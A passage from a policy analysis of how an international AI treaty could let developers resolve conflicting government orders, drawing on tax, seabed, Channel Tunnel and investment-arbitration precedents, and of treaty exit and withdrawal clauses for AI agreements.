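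Apple had faced this problem earlier in 2025, when newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users and challenged the order before a British tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand after talks between the two governments. By October, newspapers had reported a new order, this time limited to British users.

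Apple could go to a domestic tribunal, but a treaty between states normally gives a company no right to bring a claim under it. The company can ask its home state to complain, but international law lets the government decide whether to do so. The government may prefer to protect its relations with the other country, and it is unlikely to complain about an order it issued itself.

Treaties in five other fields give companies a larger role.

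| Precedent | Who starts the procedure | Who decides | What the company can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK data access agreement | The company that received the order | Officials of the two governments | A finding that the agreement does not cover the order |
| Tax treaties | The taxpayer | The two tax authorities, or arbitrators after two years if the treaty provides for them | Relief from double taxation |
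| Seabed mining contracts | The contractor or the International Seabed Authority | Commercial arbitrators or the Seabed Disputes Chamber | Enforcement of the contract, or damages |
| Channel Tunnel treaty | The tunnel companies or a government | One arbitral tribunal | Compensation from one or both governments |
| Investment treaties | A foreign investor | Usually three arbitrators | Usually compensation |

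### Objecting to a foreign order

American law generally forbids American communications companies from giving foreign governments the content of their users' messages, even if a foreign court demands it. The US–UK data access agreement, in force since October 2022, removes that obstacle for orders about serious crime. British authorities can send an order directly to a company such as Google. They had sent more than 20,000 by October 2024, while American authorities had sent 63 to British companies.

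Article 5 of the *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, published by the US Department of Justice, allows a company to object to an order if it reasonably believes that the agreement does not cover it, for example because the order targets an American. The company normally objects first to the British authority that sent the order. If the company is not satisfied with the answer, it can go to the American authority, which can decide that the agreement does not apply.

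This decision does not cancel the British order, whose legal force comes only from British law. The company again faces one country demanding the data and another forbidding it to comply. The agreement gives private parties no remedy of their own and sets no deadline for either authority to answer. However, companies keep their rights to object in court. As Bloomberg Law explains, anyone affected by a British production order under the relevant statute can ask a British court to change or revoke it.

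An American statute offers a similar remedy when an American order would make a company break the law of a partner country. The company has 14 days to ask a court to modify or quash the order, provided that the user whose data is sought is a foreigner living abroad. Until the court decides, the company must preserve the data but normally does not have to hand it over. The same rule would suit demands for a developer's logs or test results, because a short delay does little harm if the evidence is preserved.

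### Making two tax authorities talk

Tax treaties routinely deal with conflicting government decisions. Suppose an American company sells software to its French subsidiary for €50 million. France decides that a fair price would have been €40 million, so it adds €10 million to the subsidiary's taxable profit. The United States still taxes the parent on the full €50 million, so the group pays tax on the same €10 million twice.

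Article 25 of the OECD's Model Tax Convention, the template for most tax treaties, lets the company take its case to either country's tax authority within three years, without going to court first. If the complaint seems justified and the authority cannot solve the problem alone, it must try to reach an agreement with the other authority. This is called the mutual agreement procedure.

The two authorities only have to try to agree, so the OECD added arbitration to the model in 2008. If they have not agreed within two years of receiving the information they need, the company can require them to send the remaining issues to arbitrators. The company is not a party to the arbitration, although the OECD's sample rules let it submit its position in writing. The decision binds both governments unless the company rejects the agreement that implements it. A company cannot use arbitration to reopen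 an issue that a court in either country has decided.

Many tax treaties leave out the arbitration clause. China, for example, joined a multilateral tax convention in 2017 without accepting its arbitration chapter. In several American treaties, arbitrators must choose one government's proposal or the other's without changing it. Each side therefore has a reason to make a moderate offer, and may settle to avoid losing everything.

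This procedure comes closest to what a frontier developer needs. It lets a company force two governments to deal with a conflict, but not sue either of them for damages. The main problem is that it is slow. According to the OECD, disputes closed in 2023 about prices within a corporate group took about 32 months on average. Tax authorities can refund money with interest after three years, but by then a developer would have replaced the model.

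### Contractors and the Seabed Disputes Chamber

A seabed mining company can directly enforce its contract with the International Seabed Authority. Article 187 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the Seabed Disputes Chamber hear their disputes about the contract, the refusal of a contract, or damage for which the Authority is liable.

Either side can instead take a dispute about the contract's meaning to commercial arbitration. Under Article 188, the arbitrators may not interpret the convention. If their decision depends on what the convention's seabed rules mean, they must refer that question to the chamber and follow its answer. An AI agreement could divide cases the same way, with arbitrators deciding whether a developer delivered its logs on time and a single court deciding what "deployment" means for every developer and party.

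Under Article 189, the chamber cannot replace the Authority's discretion with its own or declare the Authority's regulations invalid. It can decide only whether, in a particular case, the Authority broke the contract or the convention or misused its powers. An AI court with the same limits could overturn a mistaken pause order against one developer, but not the training threshold itself. Article 190 gives the sponsoring state notice of the case and a right to take part, so a government can comment before a ruling affects its own obligations.

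A contractor would still get little help from the chamber when two governments disagree. Its contract is with the Authority, so it cannot normally sue its sponsoring state there over a national order. No contractor was known to have brought a case to the chamber by late 2025, so nobody knows how quickly it would rule.

### Suing two governments in one place

The Channel Tunnel companies could bring both the British and French governments before one tribunal. The two governments signed a treaty authorising the tunnel in February 1986. In March they signed a concession agreement with the companies, and it runs until 2086 (Getlink, *The founding documents for the Fixed Link*). The arbitration rules in FCDO (1992) apply to disputes under the treaty and under other agreements between them that refer disputes to the same tribunal.

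In 1999 the French government opened a hostel for migrants at Sangatte, near the French entrance to the Channel Tunnel. Many residents tried to reach England by breaking into the terminal and boarding trains. The break-ins cost the tunnel companies money, and Britain charged them penalties for migrants who got through. The companies could put up fences, but only the French state could close the hostel or send more police, and only Britain could stop charging the penalties.

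The companies filed their claim on 17 December 2003. In January 2007 the tribunal held both governments liable for failing to prevent the break-ins (summarised in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Eurotunnel Arbitration*). It based liability mainly on clause 2.1 of the concession, which required the governments to take the steps necessary for the tunnel to operate. The tribunal rejected a separate claim that subsidies to the ferry company SeaFrance were discriminatory.

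The arbitrators disagreed about Britain's liability. *Dissenting Opinion of Lord Millett* accepts that both governments owed the duty but argues that, with one exception, Britain was not legally liable for the losses connected with Sangatte. In separate courts, each government could have blamed the other, and the companies might have lost both cases. Because one tribunal heard the claims against both governments, the companies did not have to work out in advance which was at fault.

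The companies waited more than three years for this ruling, and Getlink reported that the tribunal would set the amount of compensation later. France had closed the hostel in 2002, before the claim began. The case is therefore a good model for compensation, but not for resolving a conflict while it is still going on.

A joint concession would also be hard to use for a model that a developer sells in fifty countries, because every host state would have to sign it. It would be more practical for a large data centre that two governments supervise together. They could promise the developer to coordinate their orders and to compensate it for losses if they failed.

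### How a developer might use an investment treaty

States have signed more than 2,500 treaties that protect foreign investors, according to *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026). Most let an investor claim damages from the host state through investor-state arbitration. The investor doesn't need its own government's permission, and courts in most countries will enforce the award.

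Suppose an American developer spends $2 billion on a data centre in South Korea, which then joins an AI treaty that prohibits the training runs the developer planned to do there. The developer could bring a claim under the US–Korea trade agreement, but it would first have to show that it had an investment in South Korea. The data centre would almost certainly count as one, but a developer that only sold customers there access to its model from California might not have one. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian company that made medicines in Canada for American patients lost because the tribunal considered it an exporter, not an investor.

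The developer would then have to show that South Korea broke a promise in the agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar, 2026) considers two arguments. The first relies on the duty of fair and equitable treatment, which appears in most investment treaties. The developer would argue that it invested before any such restriction existed and that the new rule frustrated its legitimate expectations. The second is indirect expropriation, in which a government leaves the developer as owner but removes most of the investment's value.

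Both arguments have weaknesses. Tribunals accept that investors cannot expect the law to stay the same, and a developer that had publicly warned about AI risks would find it especially hard to claim surprise. The US–Korea agreement also ties fair treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law, which is narrower than the standard in many other treaties. The expropriation claim would fail if the developer could still earn a reasonable return by serving customers from the data centre.

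A demand for technical information could cause the government more trouble. Lightfoot and colleagues note that some newer agreements forbid host states from forcing investors to transfer technology or proprietary knowledge. A rule requiring developers to give regulators access to a model before it is approved might breach this ban, even if the rule was meant to ensure safety. An AI agreement that relies on inspections should therefore state that giving a regulator confidential access is not a forced transfer.

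South Korea could reply that it had regulated in good faith, for a public purpose and without discrimination. It could also rely on national security. A footnote to the US–Korea agreement requires a tribunal to find that the security exception applies whenever a government invokes it, which would probably end the case. Other treaties leave tribunals more room to review such claims.

Arguing that the AI treaty required the restriction would help less. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), a tribunal accepted that Hungary was not liable for complying with a binding European Commission decision, but the EU was a party to the investment treaty at issue. An international AI body would not be a party to older investment treaties, so a tribunal might not give the body's decisions the same effect.

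### What the tobacco cases show

Philip Morris used investment treaties to challenge two countries' health laws. Uruguay had prohibited companies from selling more than one version of each cigarette brand and required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each pack. In 2010 the company brought a claim for about $22 million under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The tribunal rejected the claim in July 2016, holding that both rules were reasonable health measures and that Uruguay had not promised Philip Morris that it would leave the law unchanged. One arbitrator disagreed about the ban on multiple versions.

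Australia defeated Philip Morris's claim over cigarette packaging without a ruling on the law itself. The government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging. Philip Morris's Hong Kong company bought the group's Australian business in February 2011 and then claimed damages under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015. It found that the company had abused its rights by reorganising to gain treaty protection when it could already foresee the dispute.

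The Australian ruling matters for AI because the United States has no investment treaty with Britain, Japan or China that would let an American developer bring such a claim. The developer would need to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the host. A tribunal would be more likely to accept this arrangement if the subsidiary already owned the investment before the restriction was foreseeable, so developers may arrange the ownership of their foreign data centres with future claims in mind.

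Even a failed claim can influence governments. New Zealand said in 2013 that it would wait for the result of the Australian cases before introducing plain packaging, and it passed its law only in 2016. Uruguay spent about $10 million defending itself, with help from Michael Bloomberg's foundation. The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million of this.

Governments responded with a carve-out, a clause that excludes a subject from arbitration. Article 29.5 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries in force since December 2018, lets a party refuse arbitration of any investor's claim against a tobacco control measure. It can do so even after the investor has filed the claim, and the tribunal must then dismiss it. Other governments can still challenge the measure through the agreement's state-to-state procedure.

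An AI agreement could exclude claims against measures that carry out its safety rules. The clause would have to specify which measures qualify, because a government might call a ban on foreign chatbots a safety rule when it really wants to protect a domestic company. One solution is to require the government to notify the joint committee of the measure, and to remove the protection if independent experts find no plausible connection between the measure and an agreed rule.

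The carve-out must also apply to older investment treaties. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later treaty takes priority between states that have joined both. If Canada and Japan joined the AI agreement, it could override their earlier promises to each other's investors. But it could not remove the rights of investors from a country that did not join. Members would have to renegotiate their investment treaties with that country or accept the risk of claims.

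### Are claims about AI likely?

Technology companies have brought few investment claims so far, and Lightfoot and colleagues found that most did not concern new regulation. The results have been mixed. Neustar lost its case over Colombia's refusal to renew its contract to manage the ".co" internet domain. Uber notified Colombia of a dispute in December 2019 after an order against its service, but a Colombian court revoked the order a few months later and Uber did not pursue arbitration.

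The closest case to frontier AI is Huawei's claim against Sweden for excluding it from 5G networks on security grounds. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes the case as ongoing and treats it as a guide to future AI disputes. A ruling could show how much evidence a government needs before excluding a foreign technology, although the risk of spying through a network differs from the risk of an AI agent escaping.

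Lightfoot and colleagues expect more claims as regulation grows, and Eftekhar agrees. Two of the Lightfoot paper's three authors work at Cooley, a law firm that could benefit from more claims, but the amounts at stake make the prediction plausible. Eftekhar cites a UN estimate that in 2025 data centres received more than 20% of worldwide greenfield investment, meaning investment in new facilities abroad.

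Governments may also face claims for regulating too little. Lentner (2025) finds that copyright owners could bring some claims under investment treaties against a state that lets developers train on their work without permission. A government could therefore face claims from developers if it tightened its rules and from publishers if it did not.

Investor-state arbitration does not settle the conflict between two governments. A treaty tribunal normally hears a claim against one host state and awards money, so the second government's order stays in place. A purely American company also cannot use an investment treaty against the United States, so Anthropic could not have challenged the June directive this way. An AI agreement should exclude investor-state claims and give developers a faster procedure instead.

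### Should developers have standing at all?

The best reason to give developers some standing is that they usually notice a conflict first. Two regulators may each send a developer a confidential order without knowing about the other's. The developer has both orders and knows which parts conflict. It also knows whether there is a technical solution, such as letting the foreign inspectors send their questions through cleared American staff.

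Fairness is another reason to hold a hearing before experts. When the American directive arrived, Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern. The company says it received only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants the process to be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the evidence as weak, and outsiders could not check its account. A hearing would have tested both sides' claims.

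Fortune (2026) reports that the US government worked with Anthropic for two weeks before it relaxed the controls. A large company with an office in Washington can negotiate informally, but a small foreign developer, or a hospital abroad that depends on the model, is in a much weaker position. A formal procedure would at least give every developer the same way to start talks.

Critics worry most about regulatory chill, in which a government delays or weakens a rule because it fears a lawsuit. Banque de France's *Investor‑state dispute settlement mechanisms* (2026) describes this risk in climate policy, where investors may claim compensation when a state ends a fossil fuel contract. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Ending Investor State Dispute Settlement mechanisms* (2026) quotes a UN expert's estimate that fossil fuel and mining companies alone have won over $100 billion.

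That total includes cases in which governments seized property or broke contracts, so it does not measure regulatory chill. New Zealand's three-year wait is better evidence of it. A regulator with ten employees would find it even harder to order a pause if a mistake could cost its country billions of dollars. Most of this problem comes from the possibility of damages, so giving developers a right to a quick answer would be much less dangerous than giving them a right to claim lost profits.

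Another serious objection is that a developer, with more lawyers than most regulators, could cause delays by filing one complaint after another while it kept selling the model. The treaty could prevent this by keeping safety orders in force during the procedure, allowing only one complaint about each conflict, and charging the developer for frivolous complaints.

Another objection is that the public would have no matching right. If two governments agreed to weaken a test, the developer would be satisfied and nobody else could complain. An AI agreement could solve this by following the Aarhus Convention on environmental information and participation, whose compliance committee accepts complaints from members of the public and can recommend changes to the government concerned. Researchers, users and people harmed by a model could then report that a government was not enforcing the rules. Experts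 would have to filter these complaints, because a popular model could prompt thousands of them.

On balance, developers should be able to start a procedure and give evidence, but not to obtain damages or block a safety order. This gives them less than an investment treaty would, but it would be more useful in most cases because a company with two conflicting orders mainly needs to know which one to obey.

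### A right to start talks

The tax procedure could work for AI with much shorter deadlines. The developer would notify both regulators, identify the two orders and explain why it could not obey both. The regulators would have to speak to each other within two days and give a joint written answer within 14. If they did not agree, the developer could ask independent experts to decide, within another 14 days, whether the orders conflicted and which one should apply for the time being. Either government could still take the underlying legal question to a state-to-state panel.

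In the example of the British inspectors, the two regulators might discover on the first day that the American government was worried only about the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The inspectors could then test the model on the developer's servers without copying anything. The United States would have to amend its directive to allow this, but could do so quickly.

The procedure would fail if one government refused to talk. In tax cases, the prospect of arbitration discourages such refusals. For AI, the treaty could let the experts decide using whatever evidence they had, so a government that refused to talk would lose the chance to influence the result. The United States and China might reject even a temporary decision by outsiders. In a conflict between those two, the developer might get only the right to force a meeting, which is more than existing AI agreements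 offer.

Some orders are also secret. British law, for example, can forbid a company to reveal that it has been ordered to provide access to data, so the developer could not tell the American regulator about the conflict without committing an offence. The agreement should require each party to let developers disclose such orders to named officials in the other party's regulator, who would have to keep them secret. If a government considers an order too sensitive to disclose this way, it should not use it against a foreign developer whose home state has joined the agreement.

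Written submissions are a weaker alternative to standing. Governments would run the procedure, but the developer could send its evidence to the decision-makers. In the Uruguay case, the World Health Organization and its regional office for the Americas submitted a brief supporting the health measures, and the tribunal relied on it. Submissions cost little and can also come from the public, but they help only after a government has started a case, so they cannot reveal a hidden conflict. They would work best alongside a right to start talks.

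Both designs should leave safety orders in force while the case is pending. Some orders will be wrong, and a developer that loses customers during a mistaken pause will not get them back. The government that issued the order should have to justify it to the experts within a few days and withdraw it if it cannot. If the experts find that the government acted in bad faith, it could reimburse the developer for direct costs, such as idle chips, but not for profits the developer hoped to make. National courts could still review the order under domestic law.

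### Which order should the company follow in the meantime?

While the governments talk, the developer should follow the order that stops or limits the dangerous activity, and neither government should punish it for doing so. The developer can delay responding to a demand for information if it preserves the evidence, unless the regulator needs the information to stop an incident already under way.

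Defaulting to the stricter rule usually creates no contradiction. If one country requires tests for models above 10^25 operations and another for models above 10^26, a developer that tests every model above 10^25 satisfies both. If one country orders a pause and the other permits the model to run, the developer can pause without breaking the second country's law, which doesn't require it to run the model.

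The default can be expensive, but the possible harm is often much larger. Suppose a pause costs $100 million and the feared accident would cost $10 billion. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a

100 million / 10 billion = 1%

chance of preventing the accident. In practice nobody will know the probability this precisely, and some pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. The pause also has costs of its own for users, for example if a hospital relies on the model, so regulators should be able to exempt essential services.

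Sometimes neither rule is clearly stricter. One country might require a developer to publish its safety test results, while another forbids publication because the results would help someone make a pathogen. The developer should choose the action that it can reverse. In this case, it should withhold the results from the public and give them confidentially to both regulators, because publication cannot be undone.

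A stricter rule should also apply only where the country that made it has authority, unless the danger crosses borders. Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) reports that the FTC considers it potentially unfair to apply foreign censorship standards to Americans through a uniform global policy, particularly where the law does not require it. For example, a European limit on political manipulation should not automatically govern a model's answers in Ohio, but a European order to stop an AI agent that is attacking computers in several countries should apply everywhere the developer can stop the agent.

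The alternative is a home-state default, under which the developer always follows its home state's orders. This rule is simpler because nobody has to argue about which order is stricter, and the home regulator probably knows the company best. But many leading developers are American, so US orders would take priority in much of the world. Host states would also have to tolerate a model they considered dangerous whenever the home state approved it. Few would want to after the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US regulator certified before its two fatal crashes.

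The June directive made host states more aware of this dependence. According to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to prevent foreign governments from deciding whether Europe has access to important AI systems. A treaty that gave the home state priority in every conflict would let foreign governments make that decision, and would also encourage developers to base themselves wherever the rules suit them best.

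The stricter-rule default is therefore better, but national law needs to protect developers who follow it. The EU's blocking statute already provides similar protection. It forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but the European Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU. An AI agreement should make this protection automatic, because a developer with two days to act cannot wait for a permit. The protection would end when the regulators or the experts answered.

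Under these rules, the American developer would keep the British inspectors out for now, because the American order limits access to the model. The developer would preserve the model and its logs and immediately notify both regulators. Britain could bar the developer from releasing the model there until the inspectors had tested it. If the United States still blocked the inspection after 28 days, Britain could treat the model as having failed, so an American secrecy order could not get an untested model into the British market.

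## When may a country suspend or leave the agreement, and what happens to the developer?

If the United States kept blocking British inspections and Britain kept excluding American models, one of the two governments might eventually decide it would be better off outside the agreement. The treaty's exit clause would mainly determine how soon it could leave and what obligations its developers would still have afterwards. General treaty law covers anything the clause does not.

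### Leaving without an exit clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty as its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving under either exception must give twelve months' notice.

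In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer (2012) traces this vague rule to a disagreement among its drafters. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, thought treaties on trade or technical cooperation implied a right to leave, but disarmament treaties did not. An AI agreement could fall into either category, since joint testing of models looks like technical cooperation and a ban on large training runs looks like disarmament.

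Governments have lost arguments over whether they could leave a treaty that has no exit clause. In 1997, for example, North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, but the UN Secretary-General took the view that it needed the consent of every other party. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty, apparently accepting that it was still a member.

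Article 60 covers serious breaches. If one side of a two-party treaty violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other side can suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do this if they all agree, and a state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes everyone's position. A secret training run far above an agreed limit might well meet that test, and every other party could then lawfully exceed the limit too.

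That outcome would be legal but dangerous. Article 60 already prevents states from responding to a breach by suspending rules that protect people under humanitarian treaties. An AI agreement could similarly let injured parties suspend benefits, such as recognition of the violator's approvals, but not their own duties to contain dangerous models. A government might not keep to a training limit while its rival exceeded it, so the agreement would also need a quick way to stop the rival.

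Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that these conditions might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than member countries. That seems doubtful, because any competent negotiator would foresee that possibility. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this doctrine to escape a treaty on Danube dams, even though communism had collapsed and the project had become less profitable. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that scholars disagree about whether the doctrine works in practice.

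After a state leaves, Article 70 releases it from future duties but preserves rights and obligations that the treaty has already created. This gives a developer little protection, because the provision covers the rights "of the parties", meaning states, and the UN commission that drafted it explained that it did not deal with the vested interests of individuals. An approval can outlast the agreement only if the agreement provides for that.

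### The main types of exit clause

Many treaties let a party leave for any reason if it gives notice. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires about three months' notice and the EU–UK trade agreement about twelve. Helfer describes the usual notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs with no justification. Japan used such a clause to leave the international whaling convention. It gave notice in December 2018, its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and Japanese boats resumed commercial whaling the next day.

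Arms control treaties more often let a country leave only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing government has to explain those events, which makes leaving more embarrassing. But it normally decides for itself whether they justify leaving, so no one else can refuse its exit.

A treaty can also run for a fixed term. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the two countries used the one five-year extension it permitted. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation, although the treaty had no clause allowing this. The treaty expired in February 2026. Fixed terms force governments to reconsider an old agreement, but the agreement can lapse if they are in a dispute when it comes up for renewal.

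Partial suspension leaves the rest of a treaty in force, as the EEA's rules on unadopted laws are meant to do. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that leaves must normally leave the whole treaty, so negotiators who want to allow partial exit have to write it into the text. An AI agreement could let a country leave the chapter on recognising approvals but require it to keep reporting incidents. It should not let a country drop the training limits while keeping its access to foreign markets.

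Under linked termination, ending one agreement also ends others. The EU and Switzerland linked seven agreements from 1999 in this way, on subjects including the free movement of people, air transport and product approvals. If either side ends one, all seven cease to apply six months later. In 2014 Swiss voters approved immigration quotas that conflicted with free movement, but parliament gave local jobseekers priority instead of imposing quotas. In 2020 about 62% of voters rejected a proposal to end free movement. The risk of losing the other six agreements was a central argument in that campaign, though voters had other reasons as well.

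Linking an AI agreement to trade in chips would similarly discourage countries from leaving. The link should cover only areas that help a country develop AI, not its medicines or food exports. Otherwise a dispute about model testing could damage cooperation in other fields.

### How often do states leave?

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or roughly one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5%) had any withdrawals, so withdrawals cluster in a few treaties. The count gives an obsolete labour convention the same weight as a major security treaty, and it leaves out threats to withdraw, which can also change how other members behave.

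A newer dataset in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* contains more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties registered between 1919 and 2019. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Countries committed to international cooperation, such as Canada and Sweden, were among those that left most often, even relative to the number of treaties they had joined, so withdrawal is often routine.

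The low rate for security agreements may partly reflect how hard they are to leave. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them between two countries. According to Helfer, 60% had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods are six and twelve months.

American practice matters more for frontier AI than these averages. Galbraith (2018) wrote that presidents rarely leave important agreements because doing so is politically difficult, though legally easy. The political difficulty has since diminished. The United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020, and it has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

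A long delay before withdrawal can shorten the time a country spends outside an agreement, as the first US exit from the Paris Agreement shows. The agreement barred withdrawal notices for three years after it took effect and then required another year's notice. Donald Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, but the United States remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. His successor rejoined, and the country was outside for only 107 days. When the United States withdrew a second time, the three-year bar had expired, so the exit took only a year.

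### North Korea and the missile defence treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave because of extraordinary events if it gives three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many other parties have never recognised the withdrawal, and the United States still regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty, according to Finke.

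Better drafting could have stopped North Korea from counting the days that passed before it suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It probably could not have stopped North Korea from leaving, since the country went on to accept years of sanctions rather than give up its weapons. An AI agreement should provide that a government that cancels or pauses its notice must restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

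Drawing on the case, the Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state that leaves remains responsible for earlier violations. It also encouraged exporters of nuclear equipment to reserve a right to take the equipment back if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement. Countries that export AI chips could put the same condition in their sales contracts and export licences.

The United States followed the withdrawal rules when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted defences against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. Work began on a new missile defence site in Alaska two days after the treaty ended. Russia considered the withdrawal a mistake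 and immediately abandoned START II, an arms reduction treaty.

Nobody could rule on whether the missile threat, which American officials had discussed for years, was an extraordinary event. A government could use the same wording to leave an AI agreement because a foreign competitor had released a better model. The agreement could require the departing government to give its evidence to independent experts, who would publish an opinion within 30 days. The experts could not stop the withdrawal, but their opinion would help other governments decide how to respond.

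### A short term or no end date?

The two most detailed AI proposals differ on almost every part of the exit clause.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | Unlimited |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Chips in the departing state | No special rule | Removed or permanently disabled before exit |

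Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental arrangements and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Under his proposal, a new organisation would spend the five years working out the conditions for safely relaxing a limit on training compute. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

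Simple conditions would be easy to manipulate. If the limits ended after a year without a serious AI incident, for example, somebody who wanted to keep them could cause one. That is a good reason to leave the conditions until later, but the compute limit would weaken in the meantime, as Finke accepts. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a limit of 10^24 operations would after five years permit models that would have needed

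10^24 × 2^(60/8) ≈ 1.8 × 10^26

operations at the start. With the two-year extension, the figure would exceed 10^27. The agreement would need to lower the limit regularly, or little would be left to relax.

Finke bases the notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. He argues that if a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to train at the limit and began construction, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, so he recommends four months' notice. He adds that this would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, short but not unusual.

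The calculation assumes that members notice the construction at once. If they notice it d months late, the notice period is N months and construction takes B months, the outsider can begin training

d + N − B

months before a departing member can. The table uses a delay of two months.

| Notice period | Construction takes 4 months | Construction takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Outsider starts 2 months earlier | Member starts 6 months earlier |
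| 12 months | Outsider starts 10 months earlier | Outsider starts 2 months earlier |

A lower training limit would require an even shorter notice period. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. But about 1,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of top speed, could perform 10^24 operations in roughly a month. An outsider could probably install that many in an existing building within weeks, so even four months' notice would be too long to keep members ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

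Scher and colleagues worry more about a country that leaves. Article XV of their draft gives it 12 months to satisfy inspectors that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. The country must hand over or permanently disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, other parties may still take protective action against it. Scher and colleagues admit they found no real precedent for such far-reaching exit conditions and that North Korea's example is discouraging.

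Article XV is probably too demanding. A government that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence would have to disarm before it could respond. It would also lose ordinary AI services, because the rule covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, including those that run a hospital's diagnostic software. Most governments in that position would rather break the agreement than follow the procedure.

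The rule is hardest to enforce against the countries that matter most. If the United States left, inspectors would have to supervise the removal of its chips on its own territory, and China would be the only other initial member of the executive council. Nobody could realistically force the United States to comply. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as remote switches that let each country disable the other's chips. These would work without the departing government's cooperation, but both countries would have to accept them beforehand.

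A long notice period also gives the departing country time to prepare. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. Its naval engineers used the time to design the Yamato, the heaviest battleship ever built, and began building it in November 1937. Twelve months' notice would match Finke's figure for the time it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre. An AI agreement should therefore stop a departing state from building large new data centres or importing advanced chips during the notice period, and inspections should continue until the last day.

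### When a court ends the arrangement

Courts can end an arrangement without notice. In 2013 the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. His case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which in October 2015 struck down Safe Harbour, the European Commission decision that more than 4,000 companies used for such transfers. The court allowed no transition period, though European regulators gave companies until the end of January 2016 before they would consider enforcement.

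The Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in 2016 and lasted until the court's second Schrems ruling in July 2020. The court expressly refused to keep the Privacy Shield in force temporarily, because companies could still use other legal grounds for transfers in some cases. Meta, Facebook's parent company, relied on one of these, standard contract terms, but in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers within five months.

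A third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe. He appealed to the Court of Justice, and as of late 2025 the appeal was pending and the framework remained in force. The General Court had judged the framework by the facts of 2023. Since 2023, Trump has removed most members of an American privacy board that helps to oversee the framework, which could matter in a later case.

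In 2006, the Court of Justice gave companies more time when it annulled the EU's approval of an agreement under which airlines gave passenger data to American authorities. It kept the related data protection decision in force for four months, partly because the agreement required 90 days' notice of termination and the EU could not use its own law as an excuse for ignoring that. Safe Harbour and the Privacy Shield were Commission decisions, so no treaty notice period protected the companies that used them.

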